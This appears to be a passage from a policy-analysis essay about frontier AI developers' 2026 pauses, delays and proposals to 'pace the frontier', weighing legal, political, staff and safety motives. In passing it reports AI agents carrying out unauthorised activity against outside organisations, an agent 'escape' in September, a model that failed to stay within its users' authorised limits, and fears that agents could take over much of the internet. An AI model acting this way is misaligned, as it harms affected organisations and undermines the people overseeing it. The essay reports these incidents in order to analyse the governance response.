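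Legal risk could also explain the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have had a claim. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in early September. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the companies may have felt legal pressure well before the public heard about the investigation.

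Staff and public pressure were rising too. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fear of new laws is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI, because it had called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, though it might still have wanted to influence what those rules required. Sincere concern is compatible with everything that happened. The timing can't show how much each motive mattered, because the same incidents alarmed managers, employees, regulators and possible claimants at once.

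OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A rival that relied on public announcements would have thought OpenAI was still paused for twice as long as the pause had lasted. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such delays make restraint harder to sustain. Outsiders also had trouble judging whether the repairs worked. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review, and by late October they had not verified the company's fixes.

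### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised.

Commercial caution would be enough to explain this decision. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants it to follow instructions, and the agent's developer could be liable if it doesn't. OpenAI may also have given up little by forgoing the upgrade, since it kept selling GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model that had reached its first customers less than a month earlier.

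OpenAI cancelled the release eight days after the September escape, during two federal inquiries, so the decision is hard to separate from the pause. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if OpenAI also stopped using GPT-6.1 in its own research. If it didn't, cancelling the release may have done little to slow the development of a successor.

### Who asked for a common rule

Some employees had already called for the industry to slow down together, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Siegler mentioned the phrase in August. Amodei (2026) adopted it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and linked to the campaign's website. The timing is consistent with staff having influenced Anthropic's leadership, but Amodei gives other reasons.

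One of his reasons is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it helps build its own successors. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't think a pause would have helped in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. They can learn far more from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

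Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which some bank supervisors have at the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that he also supported access for evaluators.

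This is close to what a race model predicts. The companies promised to let others observe them, which takes little time, and deferred limits on speed to an agreement that would bind their rivals. The evaluators could still affect the race later by showing each company whether the others were keeping such an agreement. Competition law remained an obstacle. The Chinese-language UA.News article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

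Critics attribute the companies' support to self-interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is open and most people distrust the industry. The journalist Reed Albergotti suggests a financial motive. Each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the developers could become profitable.

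Not every developer wanted a common rule. Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns. Economic models that assume identical developers don't predict this disagreement. A company that is behind may lose from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, even if it is willing to delay one of its own products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that developers use to compete, also opposed a slowdown.

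President Trump's opposition mattered more, because a limit on speed would need the federal government to enforce it. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. The voluntary White House Accord, which he signed the same week, doesn't limit speed, and neither do the federal inquiries. The inquiries could make unsafe conduct more expensive, and because the FTC can act against deceptive claims, they might also make companies more careful to keep their safety promises, or more reluctant to make any.

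The September pledges of restraint also unsettled some Anthropic and OpenAI customers before the two companies' planned share offerings, as Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*. Customers who need the best model quickly may leave a developer because it is cautious, which is the opposite of a safety boycott.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

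Exposure to an incident is a weaker explanation here than it was for OpenAI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a complete stop of six weeks would use up about half its lead.

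The actual delay is probably shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Some of this work benefits Anthropic even if it cares only about winning, because a rival that stole its model weights could catch up quickly.

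The blog Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. However, the blog points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, which makes the claim more believable than a promise in an essay.

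The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before the midterm elections of 3 November, so the results can't have caused it, though the company could have anticipated them. Its shares didn't begin trading until 19 November, so the decision can't have been a response to the share price either. The decision came after the summer's incidents, the employees' letter and the confirmation of the FTC inquiry, any of which could have contributed.

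WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because the delay was already in the October filing and Anthropic joined a stock index that same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a voluntary 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic accepts by itself, which is the pattern that race models predict. He describes the shorter wait as an experiment that might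 be extended, so the difference could also reflect caution about an untested rule.

Amodei also suggests two ways for a law to slow frontier development. It could limit the computing power developers use to improve capabilities, which is roughly the common rule in Gan's model, or block models above certain capability levels until safety has improved enough. He prefers the second. Developers could still race to each level, but arriving early would be worth less if the leader then had to wait.

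He wants these federal rules to let states go further and to leave liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low. In his view, the company's attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race to superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

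OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each level of capability. OpenAI said its September pause had hurt its competitive position, which is a reason to want the same standards for its rivals. But it didn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

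### Whether development slowed down

The available measures don't show a slowdown. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a capabilities index. The highest score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

The index could easily fail to show the pauses. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point, and Epoch's published scores for one older model differ by nearly that much between editions. Even Anthropic's six weeks would amount to only 1.6 points. Astra's score also comes too early to show any effect of the September pause or the November delay.

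At Anthropic's invitation, METR researchers reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that much of the acceleration came from AI assistance. At that rate, Anthropic could stop work completely for six weeks and still make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress over the year. The estimate doesn't cover research that is hard to specify, and METR hasn't published a comparable figure for every other developer.

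Safety effort is even harder to measure. Anthropic's figures for transferred employees don't show what share of its staff or computing power now goes to safety, and they come from the company itself. Gan's estimates of research spending combine safety with capability work. The length of a delay is a poor measure of testing, because a company may spend the time on security, wait for computing power or miss a deadline.

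The record can't show whether developers become less careful as rivals catch up, as Armstrong's model predicts. Leading American developers were only a few months apart in 2026, yet they seem to have taken more precautions in the second half of the year. That could count against the model, but developers had also seen new evidence of danger and faced a greater risk of lawsuits, both of which the model holds fixed.

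### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Isolating the effect of political pressure would require comparing similar developers that faced the same competition but different political pressures. In 2026, the same few companies faced the Hugging Face attack, the federal inquiries and the elections within five months. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't isolate the effect, because both had incidents of their own. Meta and Google differ from them in size, finances and competitive position.

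Better records could still help, since each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Explanation | What would support it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to an incident | A developer pauses after its own incidents but not after similar ones elsewhere | All serious incidents, including those that led to no pause |
| Legal risk | Pauses cover work that could harm outsiders and spare isolated research | The exact work stopped, with dates of claims and inquiries |
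| Staff and public pressure | Restraint increases after resignations or lost customers | Monthly departures and cancelled contracts |
| Fear of regulation | Restraint grows when a bill is likely to pass and fades when it fails | Internal plans before and after votes in Congress |
| Sincere concern | A developer accepts costly delays before outsiders know about the danger | Private decisions and their estimated costs |

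Monthly figures on how much computing power developers use for capability research, safety and customers would be especially useful, because they would show whether a pause reduced research or only moved it to another project. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to allow comparisons of capabilities between companies. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently.

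Anthropic plans to restart in January but has promised to extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by then. Embedded evaluators could record what counts as good enough before the deadline, then check whether the company met that standard. If Anthropic restarted without meeting it just after a rival released a stronger model, competition would be the likely reason. Sincere concern about safety would be a more plausible explanation if the company waited longer despite falling behind, especially if there had been no new incident or legal threat.
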